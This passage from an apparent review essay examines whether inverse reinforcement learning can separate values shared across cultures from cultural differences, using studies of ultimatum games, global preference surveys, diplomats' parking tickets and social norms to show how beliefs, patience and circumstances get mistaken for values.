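A researcher can also keep only the preferences between outcomes that all the populations share. A and B disagree about whether keeping 10 and giving nothing is better than an equal division of 12. But both prefer the equal division to keeping 8 and giving nothing. A scores these options 9 and 8, and B scores them 12 and 8. Both would give up 2 so that someone else could have 6. This agreement doesn't depend on the list of values, on $c$, or on the units of each population's reward. Preferences like this are probably the safest thing to call shared, but they leave many choices undecided, and each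 new population can only shorten the list of agreements.

### Does being widely shared give a preference authority?

Knowing each population's reward might not settle the shared part. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that what people do or already believe doesn't settle what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken, so learning from their existing choices is not enough to make an AI system ethical. Gabriel adds that oppressive practices can have wide support within a society, and that it may still be necessary to constrain technology to guard against them. Ng and colleagues make a similar point mathematically: if everyone's judgements depend on the same irrelevant factor, comparing people cannot distinguish it from a good reason. For example, if everybody prefers longer answers, length will be part of the shared reward.

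Gabriel favours shared principles because he agrees with the philosopher John Rawls that reasonable people will continue to differ about morality. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else, and building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. What Rawls called an overlapping consensus avoids this, because it consists of principles that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought and have had some success in curbing state violence.

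This is a good argument for giving weight to agreement, but it doesn't support everything a shared component contains. The authority comes from people endorsing a principle, and inferring a reward from behaviour doesn't show that anyone endorses it. People can also agree less than they appear to. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but also substantial disagreement about what they mean. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing the documents. Even human rights involve the same trade-off between support and guidance as the common core. Rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance, and rights to goods such as health care, which give more, have less support.

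The choice between mean, median and minimum also favours some populations over others, which matters if the result is to have authority. The mean gives more influence to populations with extreme values, the median gives each population something like one vote, and the minimum lets the population that cares least decide for all. Gabriel discusses social choice theory, which studies fair ways of combining people's views, as another route to principles for AI. Anyone who takes that route would have to justify the rule to the people it affects, and easier optimisation would be a weak reason for choosing it.

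Henrich's responders show that two groups can behave alike without endorsing the same things. A method that looked for what the groups shared would find a willingness to accept offers, although the students said they would refuse an unfair one.

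## Could differences in belief, planning or circumstance be mistaken for differences in values?

People who want the same thing can also behave differently because their beliefs differ. Suppose two proposers, a pessimist and an optimist, each divide 100 with a responder. Both care only about money and are certain that a responder would accept 50. The pessimist thinks a responder would accept 30 half the time, which makes that offer worth 35 on average (half of the remaining 70), so the pessimist offers 50. The optimist thinks a responder would accept 30 90 per cent of the time, which makes it worth 63, so the optimist offers 30. An observer who assumes that the two have the same beliefs will call the pessimist more generous.

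The size of the observer's error depends on the belief they assume. Let $\beta$ be the amount a proposer would pay to reduce their lead over the responder by 1. An accepted offer of 30 leaves the proposer 40 ahead and is worth $70-40\beta$, while an even split is worth 50. The true $\beta$ is zero for both proposers, but the observer would infer the following.

| Assumed chance that 30 succeeds | Pessimist, who offers 50 | Optimist, who offers 30 |
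|---|---|---|
| 90% | $\beta$ above 0.36 | $\beta$ below 0.36 |
| 50% | $\beta$ above −0.75 | $\beta$ below −0.75 |

In the top row, the pessimist seems to care about equality. In the bottom row, the optimist seems to enjoy being ahead so much that they would give up at least 0.75 to extend their lead by 1.

Rawat and Rust describe structural econometrics as an attempt to work backwards from a policy to the reward, the discount factor and people's beliefs about the transition probabilities. IRL methods usually fix the last two by assumption. Giving the algorithm the true transition probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because people act on what they believe the probabilities to be.

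### Asking people what they expect

Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that everyone's beliefs match the actual frequencies. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, tested this assumption by asking people what they believed. They ran an ultimatum game over the internet with 377 proposers and 335 responders from a representative Dutch panel. Proposers chose how much of 1,000 points, worth 10 euros, to offer (0, 150, 300, 450, 550, 700, 850 or 1,000), and responders said in advance which offers they would accept. After choosing, each proposer estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer, or how many would reject it.

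Responders accepted 32 per cent of offers of 300, 93 per cent of offers of 450 and 91 per cent of offers of 550. A selfish proposer who knew these rates would offer 450 and earn about 510 points on average, compared with 410 from offering 550 and 225 from offering 300. So the 39 per cent of proposers who offered 450 did what a well-informed selfish person would do. A selfish proposer would also offer 550 if they thought that responders always accept 550 and accept 450 less than 82 per cent of the time, so the 53 per cent who offered 550 were not necessarily being generous.

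Bellemare and colleagues fitted a reward made up of the proposer's own money, a dislike of being behind and a dislike of being ahead, once using the proposers' stated beliefs and once assuming rational expectations. They then predicted behaviour in a dictator game, where the responder has to accept whatever the proposer gives. Beliefs about refusal don't matter there, so choices reflect more directly what proposers want. Different members of the panel played this game, and their choices had not been used in the fitting.

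When the model assumed rational expectations, it predicted that 67.1 per cent of dictators would give nothing and almost nobody would give 450. In fact, 7.3 per cent gave nothing and 51 per cent gave 450. When the model used stated beliefs instead, it predicted that 6.9 per cent would give nothing and 44 per cent would give 450. **The wrong assumption about beliefs made the Dutch look far more selfish than they were**, even though both versions used the same choices.

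In the model, similar behaviour can also come from different values. It predicts that young, well-educated men and older, less-educated men would both mostly make near-equal offers in the ultimatum game. The young men would do this largely because they expected responders to refuse lower offers, and the older men because they disliked having more than the responder. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, the young men would give less.

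Stated beliefs varied a lot from person to person, but did not differ significantly with age, education, income or sex (p = 0.72). Beliefs therefore don't explain the differences between these Dutch groups. The study covered only one country, so it can't show whether beliefs differ more between countries.

Using the method across cultures would also require the belief questions to work equally well everywhere. Even in the Netherlands, proposers expected fewer acceptances when the question was about accepting than when it was about rejecting, and Bellemare and colleagues had to assume that true beliefs lay in between. If the effect of wording varied between languages, it could look like a difference in beliefs and distort the estimated values. The proposers also answered after making their offers and earned nothing for accuracy, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify those offers.

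Beliefs and values may also be related. Bellemare and colleagues write that proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance were less averse to being behind, but the correlation in their table of estimates appears to be positive, at 0.921. Whichever sign is right, a researcher can't safely treat beliefs as independent of values.

### Looking different distances ahead

Differences in patience cause a similar problem. Suppose that helping a neighbour gives a reward of −5 today and 1 every day from tomorrow. The future rewards are worth 9 today with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes helping worthwhile, but only 4 with a discount factor of 0.8, which doesn't. An observer who assumes 0.9 for everyone can explain a group's refusal to help only by inferring different rewards, such as a daily benefit below 0.56 or an immediate loss above 9.

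Rolland and colleagues' condition for identifying a shared reward assumes that the researcher knows each person's discount factor. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied what happens when the researcher doesn't. In a small simulated task, two decision-makers shared a reward but had different discount factors. For every pair of discount factors that Yao and colleagues tried, exactly one reward (up to a constant) reproduced both policies. About 40 per cent of these rewards did badly in new tasks. A perfect fit therefore did not show that either the assumed discount factors or the reward was right.

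With three decision-makers, only the true discount factors fitted, both in this task and in two others. Each extra decision-maker adds $|S|\,|A|$ equations but only $|S|+1$ unknowns: their value for each state and their discount factor. This result depends on knowing the policies exactly. Researchers estimate real policies from limited data, so more combinations of discount factors will fit approximately. Yao and colleagues mention the same difficulty with one of their algorithms, which accepts any solution that matches behaviour within a margin. Their other algorithm ranked the decision-makers correctly by patience but did not recover their true discount factors.

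All the decision-makers in Yao and colleagues' work had the same reward. Comparing cultures would require a method that lets both rewards and discount factors vary, which they leave to future work. If a researcher applied their current method to three countries and found a good fit, that would show that patience alone could explain the differences in behavior, but it wouldn't rule out differences in reward.

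A single discount factor may also be too simple. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the number of steps people look ahead vary with the situation. They cite evidence that time pressure makes people plan less far ahead and that the prospect of a large loss can stop them from considering an option further. If this is right, pedestrians in a city with faster traffic might plan differently from those elsewhere, even if they want the same things.

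The method, SC-AIRL, extends adversarial IRL by learning one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and estimates the value of later rewards. SC-AIRL then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The data came from 52 people who guided a figure across a simulated street and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. In episodes not used for training, SC-AIRL predicted the exact action 64.7 per cent of the time in the street task and 71.8 per cent in the motorway task, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for standard adversarial IRL. Measures based on the inferred planning depth also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsive action.

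These are sizeable improvements, and the correlations suggest that the depths have some psychological meaning. But SC-AIRL assigns the same reward to all participants. If some of them minded being hit by a car less than others, the method would either represent that as a difference in foresight or miss it. Using it to compare cultures would therefore risk the opposite mistake, reporting a difference in values as a difference in planning.

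### Can simplicity separate values from mistakes?

Beliefs, patience, foresight and errors all belong to the planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) pointed out that many combinations of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. This is a more serious problem than potential shaping, because observing people in more environments doesn't remove it. A planner can be any rule, including one that specifies different mistakes for each environment.

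An obvious response is to choose the simplest combination that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this isn't enough. Consider four explanations of the optimist, who offers 30:

- The optimist wants money and plans well.
- The optimist wants to lose money and always chooses the option that is worst by their own standards.
- The optimist values doing exactly what they do, and does it.
- The optimist values nothing and makes offers by reflex.

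We can measure each explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies its reward and planner. Every such program can generate the optimist's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The last two explanations are very close to this minimum because they add only a few instructions to that program. The explanation in which the optimist wants to lose money is the sensible one with the signs reversed in both the reward and the planner, so it is hardly any longer. We therefore can't rule out the absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. That preference may even favour them, since the sensible explanation also has to specify how people's values differ from their mistakes.

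One reply is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may already represent what they want and how they pursue it. The sensible explanation would then be part of the program, while the absurd ones would add steps. This may well be true of creatures that plan. But the sensible explanation would be shorter by only a few instructions, which is very little to rely on when the programs would be enormous, and the difference would depend partly on the programming language.

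The objection that nobody infers values from behaviour alone largely accepts the argument, because it relies on assumptions that don't come from the observed behaviour. We assume that people are fairly competent, that regret is often a sign of a mistake, and that what people say about their aims is some evidence of what they want. These assumptions are reasonable, and they rule out the optimist who wants to lose money.

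A more practical answer is to study people's mistakes where their goal is already known, such as in a game with a large cash prize, and assume they make similar mistakes elsewhere. This could work for comparing cultures if each group played the same game for a stake that mattered equally to it. It would fail if people plan more carefully for money than for friendship, or if one group knew the game better.

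In cultural comparisons, the competing explanations are usually much less strange than someone wanting to lose money. The pessimist and the optimist may have the same reward but different beliefs (0.5 and 0.9), or the same belief (0.9) but different values of $\beta$ (0.4 and 0). Each explanation changes only one number between the two proposers, so counting numbers doesn't favour either explanation, but asking the proposers what they expect would favour one.

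### What the record leaves out

In the village where people share or keep a meal each day, group A shared on 20 per cent of occasions and group B on 12 per cent. Suppose that members of B have nothing to share on 40 per cent of days, and that the researcher records these as days on which they chose not to share. If they share on 20 per cent of the remaining days, they share on 12 per cent of all days. The two groups then share at the same rate when they have food, but a method without data on who had food would wrongly infer that B is less generous, when the difference arises because of a lack of food.

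In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of methods for modelling how people travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward can include the effects of things other than preferences, such as unavailable options, recording errors, how people came to be in the data, and congestion caused by other travellers. The same can happen if the state omits habits, earlier plans or information that people had and the researcher lacked. In the village, someone might share only with neighbours who had shared with them the day before. Unless the state includes what happened the day before, that person will appear to share at random.

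Predicting new behaviour by the same people won't necessarily expose such a mistake. If B stays equally poor, a reward that makes B seem ungenerous will keep predicting B's behaviour well. The mistake would show if B had a good harvest and its members began to share more. Tran, Bui and Mai therefore recommend separately modelling the available options, the objective, the randomness of choice and how the data are recorded. This helps with circumstances that the researcher knows about, but a flexible reward can still treat the effects of unknown circumstances as values.

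### When behaviour depends on other people

Other people's behaviour is part of everyone's circumstances, and it can produce large differences between groups with identical values. Suppose that people in two towns gain 3 from helping when their partner also helps and lose 3 when the partner doesn't, and that refusing to help is worth zero. If a fraction $q$ of partners help, helping is worth $3q-3(1-q)$ on average. With a noise scale of 1, a town is in a stable state when the fraction of people who help matches the fraction they expect:

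$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(6q-3)}}.$$

The rate of helping is stable at about 93 per cent and at about 7 per cent, so one town can settle at the high rate and the other at the low rate, even though everyone in both has the same reward and correct beliefs. A researcher who left partners out of the model would assign helping a reward of +2.57 in the first town and −2.57 in the second, and might conclude that the two cultures have opposite values.

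Including partners in the model is necessary but may not be enough. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, by Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, studies a player who responds to an opponent with a fixed mix of actions. The player's choices reveal only the average reward of each action against that mix, up to a constant. In the helpful town, helping could be worth +3 when the partner helps and −3 when the partner doesn't, or it could be worth +2.57 whatever the partner does. Both rewards predict that 93 per cent will help. If everyone's partners stopped helping, the first reward predicts that about 5 per cent would still help, and the second that 93 per cent would.

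Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data from one fixed opponent is enough to learn a reward that reliably leads to good decisions. If the learner can vary its behaviour, its expected loss can shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many. This result assumes the player knows the learner's mix of actions and responds to it with a known noise scale. An experimenter who paired villagers with partners of known generosity would also need to make sure the villagers believed what they heard about those partners.

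### Many cultures in one environment

Researchers can remove many differences in circumstance by observing people from different cultures in the same place. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, did this with parking tickets given to United Nations diplomats from 149 countries in New York. Until late 2002, the city could ticket diplomats but couldn't make them pay, because they had diplomatic immunity. Nearly all the missions were in the same part of Manhattan, so the diplomats faced similar streets and parking shortages. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid.

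Fisman and Miguel compared unpaid tickets with an index of corruption in each diplomat's home country, based mainly on surveys of experts and investors. Allowing for the size of each mission, one extra point on the index went with an increase of 0.48 in the logarithm of violations. Nigeria scored 1.01 and Norway −2.35, so the model predicts

$$1-e^{-0.48\times 3.36}\approx 80\%$$

fewer violations at Norway's score than at Nigeria's. The standard error of 0.18 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 94 per cent, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

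Income does not seem to explain the pattern, since the relationship was about as strong after controlling for it. The relationship also held for tickets issued late at night more than five blocks from the UN, which probably had little to do with work. But the corruption index is a poor guide to individual countries. Its simple correlation with violations per diplomat was only about 0.18. Kuwait had by far the most violations, about 249 per diplomat a year, despite a better-than-average corruption score. Colombia and Ecuador had none, although their scores were much worse than average.

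In November 2002 the city began removing the diplomatic number plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by more than 98 per cent. This change in circumstances had a larger effect than the difference between Nigeria's and Norway's scores. An observer might have concluded from the earlier violations that some diplomats had little respect for parking rules, yet nearly all of them obeyed the rules after the change.

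The crackdown also provides a second environment, which helps to identify rewards. The relationship with corruption was proportionally about the same before and after, which suggests that something the diplomats brought with them continued to matter. However, Fisman and Miguel did not fit a reward function, and that something could have been any of several things.

Differences in belief could explain why diplomats from different countries parked differently in New York, even though they shared the same environment. Unpaid tickets became more frequent the longer diplomats stayed, perhaps because they learned that nothing would happen to them. The proportional increase was larger for diplomats from less corrupt countries, although they started from a much lower level. Some new diplomats may therefore have parked legally because they overestimated the risk of punishment.

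A Norwegian diplomat might also have expected tickets to harm a career at home, while a Nigerian might not. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of this and found few. A search of 504 European news outlets turned up only 25 stories on the subject, mostly about the problem in general, and diplomats with early violations did not leave New York sooner. They admit that neither finding is conclusive, because diplomats may have avoided tickets to avoid punishment. If so, they say, the tickets would reflect what a diplomat's home country tolerates more than the diplomat's own values.

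Governments also choose their diplomats, and different governments may favour different kinds of people. Fisman and Miguel could not test this rigorously, but they thought it unlikely to matter much because diplomats everywhere need similar education, experience and English. Even if they are right, a country's diplomats may park very differently from its other citizens.

### Samples that differ in more than culture

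Ordinary studies have the same problem with selection. If a researcher recruits students in one country and pensioners in another, the samples differ in age as well as nationality. The Dutch ultimatum game shows how much this could matter. Among proposers under 35, 36.4 per cent offered 550, compared with 65.6 per cent of those over 54. Imagine two samples drawn from these groups. One is 80 per cent young and the other is 80 per cent old. The shares offering 550 would be

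$$0.8\times36.4+0.2\times65.6\approx42\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\times36.4+0.8\times65.6\approx60\%.$$

Everyone in both samples is Dutch, yet this gap of about 18 percentage points would look like a substantial cultural difference. If the researcher reweights both samples to be half young and half old, both figures become 51 per cent.

Deciding what to adjust for is harder than the arithmetic, which is simple. In *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability*, Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022) propose that researchers first write down a causal model of how culture, people's other characteristics and the recruitment of the sample produce the data. Researchers can then use simple graphical rules to work out which comparisons the data can support and how to analyse them. Deffner and colleagues demonstrate the approach with simulated and real data.

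Whether to adjust for a circumstance such as cooperative membership depends on the causal model. Suppose that in each of two cultures, members of village cooperatives share 50 per cent of what they have and non-members share 30 per cent. If members make up 20 per cent of the first culture's sample and 70 per cent of the second's, the averages are 34 and 44 per cent. Adjusting for membership removes the whole difference, which is correct if the researcher happened to recruit too many members in the second culture. But if that culture's customs lead more people to join cooperatives, and joining makes them share more, the 10-point difference is an effect of culture and adjusting for membership would hide it. The same numbers fit both explanations, so the researcher has to know something about how people join cooperatives and how the sample was recruited.

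Even then, it isn't clear that the 10 points reflect values. Members may share more because they care more about others, or because the cooperative punishes those who don't share. Deffner and colleagues offer a way to decide which populations researchers can compare, but after a sound comparison of behaviour, researchers must still infer the reward behind it.

Adjustment also relies on accurate measurements. *Methods in causal inference part 3* discusses two sources of error in comparative cultural research: mismeasured characteristics and samples restricted to part of the population of interest. Researchers often test whether a questionnaire has the same statistical structure in every group, but the paper explains that such tests can't correct these errors. Researchers also can't adjust for something they never recorded. If two countries' samples matched perfectly on age, education and income,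 but one contained mostly pessimists and the other mostly optimists, the pessimists would still look more generous unless the researchers had asked participants what they expected.

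## How much do measured preferences differ between cultures, and how much within them?

Any algorithm would calculate a small cultural component if people in different countries wanted nearly the same things. A single reward for a country would also describe few of its people if their preferences varied widely. Economists and anthropologists have measured both kinds of difference with surveys and experimental games, without fitting a reward function.

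### Six preferences in 76 countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which covers 80,000 people in 76 countries that together have about 90 per cent of the world's population. The polling company Gallup asked a representative sample in each country, usually about 1,000 people, 12 questions. The answers give six measures. The third column of the table shows how much of each measure's variance lies between countries, and the last column shows where the measure would belong in a model of choice.

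| Measure | Questions | Variance between countries | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Money today or more in 12 months; willingness to wait | 13.5% | Discount factor |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected €1,000 to donate; willingness to give to good causes | 12.3% | Reward |
| Positive reciprocity | Value of a thank-you present for a helpful stranger; willingness to return favours | 12.0% | Reward |
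| Risk taking | A sure sum or an even chance of a prize; willingness to take risks | 9.0% | Reward |
| Trust | Whether other people have only the best intentions | 8.2% | Beliefs about others |
| Negative reciprocity | Willingness to take revenge and to punish unfairness | 7.0% | Reward |

On average, about 10 per cent of the variance lies between countries and 90 per cent within them. For each measure, average preferences differ significantly at the 1 per cent level in roughly four in five of the 2,850 pairs of countries. But with samples of 1,000, even quite small differences in averages can be significant when the two populations mostly overlap.

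One of the largest regional gaps is in patience, where the United States, Canada and Australia average 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean and South American countries average 0.21 below it. If patience follows a bell curve with a typical spread in each place, a random person from those three countries is more patient than a random South American about 76 per cent of the time.

Patience also has the largest share of its variance between countries. It is represented by the discount factor rather than the reward, so if a method assumes one discount factor for everyone, differences in patience would wrongly appear as differences in values. Trust causes a similar problem because Falk and colleagues regard it as at least partly a belief.

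The 10 per cent figure is probably too low, because people often answer the same question differently on another day. These inconsistencies exaggerate the differences between individuals but mostly cancel out in a national average. Falk and colleagues report that when people answer a single question of this kind twice, the two sets of answers typically have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.55, the average share of variation between countries rises to about 18 per cent, and the share for patience to about 25 per cent. Even with a very pessimistic correlation of 0.33, the shares would triple, and most of the variation would still be within countries.

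### What a person's country predicts about them

These figures allow a rough comparison between knowing a person's country and knowing their survey answers. Suppose a developer wants to estimate one person's altruism, 10 per cent of the measured variance is between countries, and the retest correlation is 0.55. Knowing the person's country removes about 18 per cent of the uncertainty (the variance) about their true altruism. Asking them the survey's two questions on altruism removes 55 per cent. Combining the two removes 59 per cent, so the country adds very little once the person has answered.

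A reward fitted to a population is therefore a poor substitute for even a small amount of data about an individual. It is more useful when no such data exist, as when a self-driving car has to predict what an unknown pedestrian will do, or when the aim is to predict a total, such as a country's savings.

Regions may also tell us more about people's preferences than countries do. Falk and colleagues regressed preferences on country, age, sex and self-reported mathematical ability. When they replaced countries with regions within countries, the share of variance explained rose from 13 to 22 per cent for positive reciprocity and from 13 to 19 per cent for altruism. Some of this increase is automatic, because a regression with more categories always fits at least as well.

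Patterns between countries can be the opposite of patterns within them. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of work by Becker, Falk and others, reports that richer people are often more willing to take risks than their compatriots, but average willingness to take risks is frequently lower in more developed countries. A researcher who inferred individual preferences from national rewards could therefore wrongly conclude that richer people are less willing to take risks.

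Small differences between countries can add up across preferences. Two countries that differ by half a standard deviation on each of six unrelated preferences are about 1.2 standard deviations apart overall, so an algorithm could guess a person's country more accurately from all six preferences than from any one. Knowing the country would still be a weak guide to any single preference of that person.

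### Offers in 15 small-scale societies

National surveys might miss the full range of human cultures. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the ultimatum game with 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Average offers by students in industrialised countries are typically between 40 and 50 per cent of the stake. Across the 15 societies, average offers ranged from 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village.

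This is a wide range, but the group a person belonged to explained only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers. The similarity to the survey's 10 per cent is partly a coincidence, since an offer depends on both the proposer's values and their beliefs about which offers will be refused. Still, the low figure suggests that people within a society differ from one another even when the societies chosen are very different.

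Differences in how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with non-relatives, and in how involved the society was in markets, together accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in average offers between societies. But within a society, individuals who took more part in markets, for instance by working for wages, did not consistently offer more than their neighbours.

Some of the differences were very local. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, proposers in the largest camp offered 40 per cent on average and those in smaller camps offered 27 per cent, although people often move between camps. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, the best predictor of an offer was the proposer's village. Pooling all the Hadza or all the Tsimane would hide these differences.

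Two results help to separate values from expectations about refusal. In Ecuador, the researcher paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal, yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent and the Quichua 25 per cent. Each group had only about 15 proposers, though, and the groups may still have expected different things from their partners. In three other societies, people also played the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. The Orma of Kenya gave 31 per cent, the Hadza 20 per cent and the Tsimane 32 per cent. These amounts were between 60 and 86 per cent of what the groups had offered in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal can't explain most of those offers.

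### Following local norms

People everywhere may share a willingness to do what those around them consider right, and differ only in their norms. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, with 255 adults and 833 children in eight societies, including Berlin and the Hadza. Each person chose either to keep two rewards or to keep one and give the other to an anonymous peer.

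Before choosing, each participant watched a short video of a local adult. In the version shown to adults, the speaker called both options "ok". The proportion who shared ranged from 20 per cent among the Hadza and the Shuar of Ecuador to over half in some cities. In seven societies, the adults afterwards watched one video that presented sharing as right and another that presented keeping both rewards as right, and judged which was more correct. People were more likely to have shared if they judged the sharing video more correct, and also if more people in their society did. The link with the society's judgement is the evidence for social norms, but it rests on only seven societies. The link with a person's own judgement could partly reflect people justifying a choice they had already made.

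The experiment with children is stronger evidence because House and colleagues assigned the videos at random. Compared with the neutral video, the generous video roughly quadrupled the odds that a child in the six societies would share, and the selfish video cut those odds to about a third. From about age eight, children's choices after the neutral video began to resemble those of adults in their own society.

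House and colleagues conclude that responsiveness to norms develops similarly across societies, but the evidence for this part of their conclusion is weaker. A model that assumed the same development everywhere fitted better than one that let it vary, but the advantage was only slightly larger than its standard error. Children responded reliably to norms by age four in Berlin and Phoenix, but only at about six to eight in the other four places. The youngest children may also have been doing what they thought an adult wanted.

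Other studies support this. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) found that the willingness to punish selfishness developed similarly in 603 children from six societies. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) found that brief exposure to a new group changed how children behaved. Researchers still disagree about whether people are born with special mental mechanisms for norms, the subject of *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. For IRL, whether the disposition is innate matters less than whether it is shared, since people everywhere could also have learned it.

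A shared disposition of this kind is easy to misplace. Suppose that in two towns sharing costs a person 1 unit of reward, following the local norm is worth 1, and breaking it costs 1. Keeping has no cost of its own, but it too follows or breaks the norm, so the reward for sharing compared with keeping in town $k$ is

$$R_k(\text{share})=-1+2N_k,$$

where $N_k$ is +1 if the norm favours sharing and −1 if it favours keeping. With a noise scale of 1, 73 per cent share in the generous town and 5 per cent in the selfish one. An additive split whose specific parts average zero would report a shared value of −1 and cultural parts of +2 and −2. It would appear that one town likes giving and the other dislikes it, although everyone cares equally about following norms.

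Someone who moves from the selfish town to the generous one should still share 5 per cent of the time if people in the selfish town simply dislike giving, but 73 per cent of the time if they care about following norms and the newcomer has learned the new one. Putting the norm into the state would let the algorithm represent norm-following, but the norm never changes within either town, so its effect still couldn't be distinguished from the effect of living there. The children's videos help separate the two effects because they changed the apparent norm while the population stayed the same.

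### Does the same task mean the same thing to everyone?

All these comparisons assume measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying preference respond to a task in the same way whichever group they belong to. A simple model of a survey score $x$ for someone in group $k$ with true preference $\theta$ is

$$x=a_k+b_k\theta+\text{error}.$$

Invariance requires $a_k$ and $b_k$ to be the same in every group. If only $a_k$ differs, perhaps because people in one country avoid extreme answers about their own generosity, researchers can still compare individuals within a country but not the countries' averages. In IRL, the corresponding assumption is that people with the same reward make the same choices in the same recorded state.

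As precautions, Falk and colleagues tested the questions in 22 countries, had them translated into each language and back, and adjusted the sums of money to local incomes. However, they selected the questions by how well they predicted real-money choices in Germany. Other surveys also rank countries differently. Across 35 countries, the altruism score from Falk and colleagues' survey has a rank correlation of only 0.20 with a World Values Survey question about doing good for society. The two may measure different kinds of altruism, which would be a reason not to treat "altruism" as a single feature. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) found that Maasai herders' sharing depended on the resource, how socially close the recipient was, and the combination of the two.

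*The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007) shows how much the interpretation of a task can matter. Fifty pairs of Maasai men in Kenya played a game in which each man started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give some of his money to the second, the experimenter tripled the gift, and the second player could give some money back. For half the pairs, the instructions included one extra sentence: "This is an osotua game." *Osotua* is a lasting relationship in which partners ask only for what they need and give no more than that.

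Across both roles, men gave 35.3 per cent of the money available to them in the ordinary game and 28.2 per cent in the osotua game. The amount that first players expected back fell from about 90 shillings to 64. In the osotua game, second players also returned a larger proportion to partners who had given less, which fits a custom of responding to need. There was no such relationship in the ordinary game. Because of this difference, Cronk rejects the interpretation that the men in the osotua game trusted each other less, which an algorithm would infer if it treated gifts as a sign of trust.

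The evidence is only suggestive. The difference in gifts was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.024) but would be barely significant in a two-tailed test. Cronk also assigned the men to groups by order of arrival, not at random. But both groups came from the same population, so a difference in culture can't explain the result.

Players can also apply a familiar custom to a game without prompting. The Orma called a game about contributing to a common fund "the harambee game", after their collections for roads and schools, and gave 58 per cent on average. In *Cooperation in Context*, Gerkey (2013) found that mentioning local fishing and herding collectives to players in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, changed the relationship between what they contributed and what they expected from others. A reward learned from any of these games may describe how people behave in the institution that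 the game reminds them of.

Framing probably doesn't explain all the differences between societies. Henrich and colleagues note that the researcher who ran the Machiguenga and Los Angeles games used the same procedure among the Mapuche of Chile and found an average offer of 34 per cent, between the other two averages. They also note that framing usually changes students' offers by much less than the gaps between societies. But an identical procedure can still remind people of different customs, so it doesn't guarantee measurement invariance.

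### Values common to mammals

A more ambitious proposal is to look for the shared component in biology. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that human values have three components: values common to mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the first, they use seven emotional systems described by the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. An IRL system that assumed these from the start might need fewer examples to learn what people want.

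On one view, conflicts between cultures may be conflicts between "positions", which are particular ways of satisfying a value. Suppose one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian. If the first wants spice and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant suits both. An algorithm with features for types of cuisine would report that the friends disagree about values, while one with features for spice and noodles could find the compromise.

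The main evidence for the mammalian layer is anatomical. The seven systems depend largely on deep brain structures that humans share with other mammals, and these structures vary less between species than the cortex does. But knowing that everyone can feel fear and affection doesn't tell us what people fear, whom they care for, or how they weigh fear against affection, so at best it gives us the list of values for a weighted split, but not the weights.

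Research on children gives the proposal mixed support. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, a review, finds that social bonds affect sharing in both young children and some apes, which fits a common mammalian basis. It also finds that young children are markedly selfish and in several studies share less than some apes do. In the review, children's behaviour appears to develop universally through exposure to norms, but those norms vary. An innate tendency to care for relatives and companions therefore doesn't seem enough to produce adult generosity towards strangers.

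Sarma and Hay present the layers as an informal proposal. In a later paper, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), they call it "simply one possible framing" and acknowledge major controversies in the underlying fields. They have suggested testing it by applying IRL to videos of humans and of other mammals and comparing the inferred goals. That comparison would be even harder than one between cultures, because a person and a dog differ in what they can do and know, as well as in what they want.

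## Does a reward learned in one culture fail in another?

One can test this directly by learning a reward from one country's players, retraining a policy on it among another country's players, and checking whether the policy behaves as people there do. Nouri and colleagues did this in 2012 with the ultimatum game, because they wanted virtual characters that negotiate like people from a particular country. *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters* (Nouri, Georgila and Traum, 2014) reported the same IRL results and added an attempt to set the weights by hand.

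### Players built from published percentages

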